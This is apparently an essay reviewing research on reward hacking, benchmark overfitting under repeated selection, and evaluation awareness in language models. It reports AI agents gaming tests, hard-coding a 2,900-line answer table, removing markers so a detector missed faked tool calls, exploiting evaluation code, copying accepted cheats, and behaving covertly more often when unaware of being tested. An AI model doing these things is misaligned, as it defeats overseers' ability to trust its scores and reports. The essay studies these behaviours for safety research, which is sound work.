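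The slow multiplication routine best supports Gallego's claim. Opus had rewritten a piece of code that the program used 3 times in the tested mode and 15 times in the held-out one, where it overflowed the chip's fastest memory. Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of written reasoning. That mode got slower because nothing rewarded keeping it fast, as would also happen in blind evolution. In another run, a simulation of magnets became slightly slower on the two larger tested grids, but the loop kept the change because its gain on the smallest grid outweighed those losses under the scoring rule.

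Other work suggests that gaming can come from the model itself, without an evolving population. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave programming problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. It found that both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly gamed the tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Agents built 30 systems, from small parsers to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which used those features in combination. One search method always continued from the latest version, whatever its score. A second kept the best version so far, and a third branched out from the most promising ones. With Claude Code, the visible score exceeded the held-out score by 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods. With Codex, the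 gap was largest when the search kept the best version, and with a third agent it was largest under the branching search. Stronger selection between versions therefore had no consistent effect on the gap. Even the first method involves selection, however, because the agent revises its work to pass the visible tests.

These gaps also overstate the amount of gaming, even though Zhao and colleagues call all of them reward hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but limited agent will also show a gap.

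One of those exploits arose in a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Codex first wrote a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The model supplied the variation by inventing the table, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

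Even when a language model directs the variation, earlier selection may have shaped what it proposes, because developers train these models partly by rewarding high scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which further reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

### Tampering with the check

Gallego's programs left the scoring itself alone. Two other systems did not.

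*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The language model inside it stays fixed while the software around it evolves, including its editing tools and workflow. Each new agent that can still edit code joins an archive. The system picks parents from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, and each parent analyses its own test logs and builds a modified copy of itself. Over 80 rounds, the best score on the SWE-bench coding tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Much of this improvement was real, since the best-scoring agent also scored 28.9 per cent on a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent.

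In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't invent their test results. The model sometimes wrote out what looked like a command and its output without running anything. To detect this, the software added markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. When the model faked a tool call, it tended to imitate the log, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a fake call.

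The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, because its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for. It could still invent results without being detected. This scoring exploit resembles the GenProg variant that deleted the files of correct answers.

It's hard to tell whether the model was aiming at the detector. The model was instructed to leave the markers alone, but it couldn't see the checking code, and its comment on the change reads like routine tidying: "Use structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues add, without figures, that such exploits were more frequent when the model could see the checking code. The selection rule was the same in both cases, and only the model's information differed. Blind mutation doesn't use that information, so it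 would produce exploits equally often either way.

In the second case, the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 a system that used a language model and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that the system had in effect been scoring its own work. Sakana confirmed in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The scores were unrealistically good, as with Feldt's aircraft brake, but here people outside the project were the first to notice.

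### Automated research loops

Longer searches seem to make reward hacking more common when the agent can see the score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs of agents optimising code against a public test. In 73.8 per cent of optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8 per cent on another, the public score improved but the result on separate, more realistic tasks did not. The share rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Asking agents to criticise their own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on the first benchmark, but it didn't help consistently on the second and sometimes made the problem worse.

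*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result. Their system rewrites a research agent, runs each new version on a set of AI engineering tasks, and keeps it only if its solutions do better on hidden data. The agent being rewritten sees only the public scores. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

Srikanth and colleagues then had the agents speed up graphics programs, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. They counted how often a gain measured in isolation disappeared when the program ran inside a real training job. The rate was 55 per cent for the first agent and 32 per cent for the last, compared with 39 per cent for an agent the company's engineers developed by hand. Selecting on hidden scores may well favour agents whose solutions generalise. But each rate is based on 38 cases,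 the evolved agents came from a single line of descent, and the researchers couldn't say which rewrites lowered the rate.

They also report that the system repaired a broken scoring script instead of exploiting it. Whenever one case failed, the script crashed on all of them. This fault lowered the agents' scores, so repairing it also helped them score higher. The repair is therefore little evidence of what the system would do with a fault that awarded unearned points. An agent that can patch the script that grades it could presumably also change it in harmful ways.

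### Is copying a form of inheritance?

Language models can also pick up a trick from each other without any program or model reproducing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade writing code to suit particular tests, but an agent could stop and report the fault. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test.

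Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

For this to count as evolution, cheats that the test accepts should spread more than cheats that it rejects, and to some extent they did. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But rejection limited the spread only weakly. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Ofria's filter deleted the mutants it caught, so they left no descendants, but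 in Vaid's teams a rejected cheat stayed in the file, where other agents could still learn from it.

The agents also seem to have learned from the file that cheating was permitted and how to do it. Simply telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not told this. An accepted cheat also showed agents how to get past a test that no honest solution could pass. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version rather than copying the code.

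Inheritance also requires a trait to persist, and here the parallel mostly fails. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the difference had disappeared.

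Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The work carried no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

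The cheating looks more like imitation than inheritance. It depended on text that agents could see and disappeared with that text, while the models' weights never changed. The weights did determine how susceptible an agent was. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In Gallego's loop, by contrast, each round starts from the accepted program, so a branch written for the benchmark case carries over directly to later programs. Agents could inherit accepted cheats in a similar way if the cheats entered a permanent shared memory or a later model's training data. Vaid tested neither possibility and calls it an open question whether either would cause lasting misbehaviour.

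## Benchmark scores under repeated model selection

AI laboratories use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to decide what to build and release. A benchmark used this way is a fitness function, so repeated selection could inflate its scores. It is harder to tell whether this has happened, and by how much, than it is for an evolving program, because laboratories also change their training data in ways that raise scores.

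### Where laboratories select

Selection starts with the choice of training data. Developers train small models on different mixtures of data, compare their benchmark scores, and use the best mixture for the full-sized model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive comparisons of this kind. During the main training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can continue from whichever one tests best.

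According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends up with several finished variants that differ in their final training or settings. These are about equally good overall but better at different tasks, so a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can decide which one the developer chooses. The next model builds on the chosen variant's recipe, and sometimes on its weights or outputs.

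If a laboratory builds a successor from the winning model's weights, the successor inherits everything about the winner, including any lucky fit to the test questions. If the laboratory reuses only the training recipe and trains a new model from scratch, that lucky fit disappears, and only effects that the recipe reliably produces remain. Those effects can still be specific to the test, for instance if the recipe includes a data source that happens to cover its questions.

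### ImageNet's second test

Early evidence suggested that reusing a test did little harm. ImageNet asks for the main object in a photograph, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same 50,000 test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new test had 10,000 images, and they made another 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures.

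All the models did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

*Selected results from Recht and colleagues.*

Such a drop has three possible parts:

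drop = overfitting to the original images + difference in difficulty + chance.

With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the original images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

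The new images were probably harder than the original ones. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of photographs, using only images that a larger share of the crowd workers had matched to the label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the main new test, 3.2 points below it on one of the additional tests, and 2.1 points above it on the other. All three tests had correct labels, so small decisions about which pictures to include can change scores by 14 points. But workers had matched the images in the main new test to their labels about as often as the original ones, so their choices don't fully explain the drop. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by the same amount.

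### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, which makes the two parts about equally difficult. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public score until the competition ends, so the private part serves as a held-out test.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared scores rather than rankings because chance alone can change the ranking when many entrants are nearly tied.

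The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average public score was within about two points of the average private score, and the differences went in both directions about equally often. The other five had very little test data or a split that wasn't properly random. One had a public test set of 90 items, and another took all its brain recordings from seven people.

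Roelofs and colleagues examined the top tenth of submissions separately, because the best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point too high. Gaps larger than chance would produce were fairly common, especially among the top submissions, but nearly all were small. The study therefore found some signs of overfitting, but not enough to change which submissions were good.

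### Why reuse did so little harm

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. Researchers may mostly check whether a new model beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder. Also, standard training methods can produce only certain kinds of model, so researchers try few of the models that could exploit the test.

Mania, Miller and colleagues add a third in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, which is that competing models resemble each other. Across pairs of 66 ImageNet models, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 per cent of the images. They would have agreed on 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce the amount that luck adds to a winner's score by more than a third.

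The tests were also large. In the earlier example of 25 equally good models, the winner's score was 3.5 points too high on 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, it would be only about 0.4 points too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Many tests of language models are far smaller, so the reassuring results from 2019 may not apply to them.

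Hu and Tang and Gallego found substantial overfitting in their experiments with language models, but they followed prompts and programs through a single search. Neither study measured what happens when a company chooses between trained models and builds its next model from the one it chose.

### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence about choices between release candidates comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes, much as chess federations do from game results. A model rated 50 points above another wins about 57 per cent of the votes between them.

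Singh and colleagues collected Arena data from January to March 2025 and found that some companies were testing many unreleased models there under anonymous names. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories, although LMArena, the company that runs the site, states in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that all providers may test several variants.

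The Llama 4 model that Meta put on the leaderboard also differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena described the leaderboard version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by testing many variants and releasing the best. They give two inconsistent figures, about 50 points from 20 variants and about 100 points from 10. They also ran a small real experiment with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

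The 17-point difference between the identical entries is unsurprising because each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 identical models had ratings this uncertain, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. The 38-point difference between the two variants is probably too large to be luck alone, which suggests that voters really preferred one of them. A company that releases the preferred variant has improved its product in at least that respect. The simulated gains also mix luck with real differences between variants, so they overstate how much testing many variants inflates a score.

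### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to the 100-point claim, saying the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, the company also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage. It said it doesn't let companies report their best test result: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison replied that this misses the main point, because a company can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

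Publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent selection, since the company chose that model for its score. But collecting new votes after the release reduces the part of the score that was due to luck. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private variants but marks a score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Since at least April 2026, Arena has also required companies that announce a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

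If Arena's voters have a preference that other users lack, collecting new votes doesn't remove it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data in the final training. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on a test closely related to Arena from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Private testing also supplies such data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 per cent of Arena prompts when they entered one variant and 19.4 per cent when they entered three. So even on a leaderboard with new questions every day, training on similar prompts can probably raise a score more than picking a lucky variant can.

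### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured a similar effect on fixed benchmarks. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks when training a model, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They distinguish this from training on the benchmark's own questions, which is widely considered wrong.

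One study compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. After every model received the same extra training on similar tasks, the difference almost vanished.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
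| The same lead after equal extra training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' gain from extra training | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| What remained of that gain after everyone got more training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

*Average differences between models with equal training compute, from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.*

The last two rows come from a check on the method, in which the researchers compared older models with versions of the same models that had received extra training. The versions with extra training had a lead similar to that of the newer models, and training both groups further removed it.

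Leaked answers could also have helped the newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without listing the options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in the usual format too, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

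Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the test is for. A model that has practised school mathematics may really be better at it, and a user gets the benefit without any extra training. But MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and skill at picking from four options has little use elsewhere. The scores also overstated how much more developers had learned to get out of the same amount of computing, since most of the gain disappeared when the models were given equal practice.

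Selection can produce this kind of training without anyone intending it. If a laboratory tries ten data mixtures and keeps the one with the best MMLU score, it will tend to keep one rich in multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure how much of the 7 or 19 points arose this way and how much came from deliberately adding such material.

### Specialising in what gets tested

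In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the incentive mathematically. In their model, an evaluator knows of only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer with limited resources trains a model to score well. The developer neglects the untested tasks even though no test questions leak, because effort spent on those tasks doesn't raise the score.

A simplified version with two equally important skills shows why. Suppose the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. If the published test covers only the first skill, the developer scores best by training a model with a level of 1 in that skill and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. A balanced model could have about 0.71 in both. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every relevant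 task.

Their remedy is to draw the test tasks at random and keep the choice secret until the developer has finished. If the two skills are equally likely to be tested, the specialist can expect a score of 0.5 and the balanced model 0.71, so specialising no longer gives the higher expected score. This works only if the developer believes that the other skill might be tested. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows of only one skill will specialise anyway.

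Keeping tasks secret also becomes less effective over time, because every round of testing reveals some of them and the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Using fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend continually adding tasks from neglected areas, which user complaints can help identify. In simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to a harder version of MMLU, the harm from specialisation kept growing when no such tasks were added, but peaked and then declined when they were. These results describe what a rational developer would do under the model's assumptions, not what real laboratories have been observed to do.

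### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A leak occurs when test questions or answers get into the training data. Developers now routinely search for such overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. The comparison covered identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning, because a search for identical text misses paraphrases.

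A developer can remove every leaked question from the training data and still overfit to the test by using its scores to choose between models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out test as a separate way for information about the test to reach a model. Searching the training data would not detect this. Removing copies of the test questions also does not prevent training on similar tasks.

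Models that can use tools can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, collected examples in late 2025. Some models looked up benchmark answers online. Others, working on SWE-bench Verified, found information about later versions of the software in the project's stored history. In other tests, models changed the scoring code. NIST also cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which more capable models generally cheated more often.

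NIST counts a model's behaviour as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This definition suits a study of selection because an exploit raises the score either way. NIST also notes that exploitable flaws in a test put models that follow the intended rules at a disadvantage. A laboratory that picks checkpoints by a flawed test could therefore favour the ones that exploit it, though NIST doesn't report a case of this.

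### A design that separates the causes

None of these studies separates all the causes, but a laboratory could combine their methods. Before development starts, it would collect a large pool of questions and split it randomly in half. It would use one half for every decision and keep the other hidden, as Kaggle does. It would also save the rejected candidates, since they show what models from the same recipe look like when they were not selected for their scores.

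| Cause of a high score | Open half compared with locked half | Comparison that isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among models | The winner has a larger gap than the candidates it beat | Winners against randomly chosen candidates |
| Training on similar tasks | No gap | All models after equal extra training, or the same questions in another format |
| Leaked answers | A gap in every candidate trained on the leaked data, chosen or not | The same recipe with and without the leaked questions |
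| Exploiting faulty scoring | Usually no gap | The same answers scored again after repairs |

The first row works for a single round of selection. After several rounds, every candidate descends from earlier winners, so they may all share a gap between their scores on the two halves that looks like the effect of a leak. To measure the accumulated effect of selection, the laboratory would need two lines of models that start from the same recipe and use the same training data, except where selection changes it. It would choose each new parent by its score on the open half in one line, and at random in the other. The difference between the two lines' gaps would then be due to selection.

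Doing this with the largest models would be extremely expensive, but small ones would be enough to test whether the gap grows with each generation.

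## Selecting models by alignment tests

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity not to. For example, testers may put the model in charge of a log whose figures exceed a safety limit and count how often it falsifies them. If a model fails, the developers can train it until it passes, or discard it and train another one differently. Discarding failed models is a form of selection, and there is a good argument that it is safer than training them to pass.

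### The case for discarding failures

Suppose a laboratory has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10 per cent of them work. It also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. The laboratory picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it once at the end. If the model fails, the laboratory throws it away and picks another idea.

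Out of 100 models trained in this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned one passes) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.

Now suppose the laboratory penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. Suppose also that the test is easy to get around, so that every misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps towards a better score, so it will probably find the misaligned model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, but still only 10 per cent are aligned.

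Discarding avoids this because the laboratory draws each new idea without looking at the earlier results, so misaligned models pass only at the test's error rate. However, only 18 per cent of models pass, so the laboratory needs an average of 5.6 training runs to get one that does. Adding a second test, equally accurate and with independent errors, would raise the aligned share among models that pass both to 90 per cent, but would increase the average to about 11 runs.

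The odds can easily be worse. If only 1 per cent of the ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 2 to 99, or a chance of about 2 per cent. Discarding the models that fail still roughly doubles the chance of getting an aligned model, but almost every model that passes is misaligned.

### Ideas that fail together

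The calculation treats each idea as an independent draw, but most of a laboratory's ideas come from the same few people working from the same theories, and two training runs may differ in only a few settings. If one idea fails because alignment is harder than everyone thought, the others will probably fail too.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20 per cent of the ideas work, or very hard, so that none do. The average is still 10 per cent. If the first model passes, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, as before. But if the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is only 19 per cent, because a run of failures suggests that alignment is hard. Averaged over all cases, a laboratory that keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model 35 per cent of the time.

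### Developers who learn from the results

Developers usually choose what to change by looking at how the last model failed, rather than at random. This makes selection more like training on the test, even if no test question enters the training data.

Suppose the laboratory patches one in ten failed models instead of discarding it, and the patch makes the model pass without changing whether it is aligned. The aligned share of accepted models then falls from 50 to 35 per cent. If the laboratory patches half of its failures, the share falls to 16 per cent. Even a little patching lowers the share this much because 81 of every 100 models are misaligned and fail, which is far more than the number of aligned models.

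Successors also inherit from the models that passed. Suppose a laboratory starts with an aligned model and builds 20 generations, each from the last. Each new version has a 5 per cent chance of becoming misaligned, and the laboratory retrains any version that fails the test. Without the test, the last model would be misaligned 64 per cent of the time. With the test, the figure is about 11 per cent, assuming that a misaligned line that passes once keeps passing. The test helps a great deal here, but its mistakes accumulate. Twenty passes in a row on the same test are therefore much weaker evidence than passes on twenty independent tests.

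### When training on the test is better

Other alignment researchers reply that keeping a test out of training is not always the best use of it. Training on a test usually makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. Only the product of these odds and the strength of the evidence matters, because by Bayes' rule it gives the odds that a model that passes is aligned.

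In the first example, suppose the laboratory repairs every model that fails. A pass then gives no information, since every model ends up passing. But if about half of the repairs to misaligned models really make them aligned, the laboratory does as well as it would by discarding failures, with one training run instead of 5.6. If a run costs $10 billion, that saves about $46 billion.

Timing also matters, because a model early in training may be too weak to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily. If values settle early and then persist, training on the test at that stage could produce a better model, although the same test would reveal little by the end of training. A laboratory could also run the test on small, disposable models to learn which ideas are bad and avoid wasting full-sized runs on them.

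Some tests do harm however the laboratory uses them. If a test gives higher scores to models that admit fewer mistakes, an honest model with minor faults may score lower than a dishonest one that admits none. Discarding the models that fail would then remove aligned models more often than misaligned ones.

All of this depends on how often fixing a test result also fixes the underlying problem, and nobody has measured that for alignment.

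### A simulated population under repeated tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied the effect of inheritance using a computer simulation with no real AI models. Each simulated model is a collection of 50 "beliefs" from a pool of 3,000. Each belief is a pair of numbers, a true value for the good or harm it does in the world and an alignment signal for how much it raises or lowers the test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative and its signal is positive.

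Each test question draws out a random tenth of the beliefs in the pool, and a model's score is the average signal of those it holds. Models with higher scores leave more copies. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, gives the settings as 300 models, 100 generations and 50 runs of each set-up.

In the simplest version, the result depended mainly on ρ, the correlation between signal and true value. The share of deceptive beliefs in the final population was 35 per cent with no correlation and zero with a perfect correlation. The strength of selection mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on its final makeup.

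The more alarming result comes from a version with three clusters of beliefs.

| Cluster | Average true value | Average signal | Share of the cluster that counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 | 91% |

*The last column is calculated from the spreads given in the earlier version.*

Eicher reports that when the deceptive cluster started at a proportion of 0.1, the deceptive share of the final population rose to 0.318. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because 0.1 is the weight of one cluster, while 0.318 is the share of all beliefs with a negative value and a positive signal, including many from the neutral cluster. The other two clusters had weights of 0.3 each. If the program scales the weights to add up to 1, as Eicher's description implies, the share of beliefs with a negative value and a positive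 signal rose only from about 0.30 to 0.318.

With a starting weight of 0.5, the rise was also small, from about 0.52 to 0.553. Its direction follows from the chosen distributions. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so the test can't distinguish them, and selection mainly removes neutral beliefs. Removing all of them would leave a deceptive share of about 0.60. If Eicher had given the deceptive cluster a slightly lower signal than the benign one, selection would have worked against it. The simulation therefore illustrates what happens when a test can't detect deception, but provides no evidence about whether real tests can.

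### Mutation and changing tests

Without mutation, selection is limited to the 300 collections in the starting population. Eicher then let children swap some of their beliefs for random ones from the pool. With this change, the final test score under the strongest selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not rise. In the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection got stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. Mutation kept supplying beliefs with high signals, and the test scores didn't separate the good ones from the bad.

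Eicher also tried two ways of improving the test, one of which was to add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Used alone, these questions lowered true value by 0.06. Eicher suggests that they temporarily disrupted the population, but the scoring rule could explain the drop more simply. A deceptive belief has a positive signal, so a question that draws it out raises the score of any model that holds it.

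The other improvement gradually strengthened the correlation between signal and true value, as if the evaluators were getting better at detecting harm. On its own, it reduced the deceptive share by 0.044 and the test score by 0.10, and its benefit to true value was borderline. Only combining both improvements with mutation clearly raised true value, by 0.12. This combination also reduced the deceptive share by 0.087 and barely changed the test score.

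Eicher calls this synergy, and part of the explanation is probably right. Without mutation, the population tends to become copies of a few ancestors, which leaves little to choose between, even with a better test. But Eicher didn't try the changes in pairs. According to the settings in the earlier version, the combined runs also updated the test more often and aimed for a higher correlation, 0.95 instead of 0.9, so some of the extra benefit may simply come from a better test. A real laboratory also couldn't easily copy the first improvement, because it requires evaluators to know which beliefs are harmful.

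### Evaluation awareness rises during training

Unlike Eicher's models, real models can recognise a test. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, recounts in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model Apollo saw mention, unprompted, that it might be being tested, in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases.

Apollo and OpenAI found a much larger rise when they compared early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of training OpenAI's o3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. On a set of alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks.

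In the same project, researchers trained o3 not to act covertly. Before this training, they removed every example in which the model mentioned being evaluated. Mentions of evaluation still increased, even though the training run was very small. Hobbhahn concludes that developers should expect this increase by default when they train modern models with reinforcement learning.

Recognising a test also changed the model's behaviour. It acted covertly more often when the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks into other attempts. The change was statistically clear, although the covert behaviour did not depend entirely on the remarks.

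Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a similar rise under different training. Anthropic never trained this model on prompts resembling "honeypots", test scenarios that offer an easy opportunity to do something seriously wrong. An early version's output contained fewer mentions of being tested than that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended up about the same. Anthropic suspects this was partly because it trained the model to think carefully about why a user might be asking for something, since one possible reason is to test the model.

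In Opus 4.5, this awareness seems to have had a small effect on behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested and repeated its tests, the model mentioned testing less, but misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, and in only a few settings. Suppressing randomly chosen features sometimes had an effect of similar size. Nothing changed on two of the tests, one about sabotaging research and one about framing someone for a crime.

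Newer models have not reversed the trend. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned testing more than its recent predecessors did, although one automated audit suggested the opposite. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, did so at a significantly higher rate than earlier models. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention its awareness of being tested, so counting mentions underestimates that awareness.

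Later in 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". But it gave a different reason, uncertainty after recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the o3 checkpoints more closely. They use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that lie outside the task's scenario. This is broader than evaluation awareness, since a model that follows the rules because a monitor might catch it is metagaming whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

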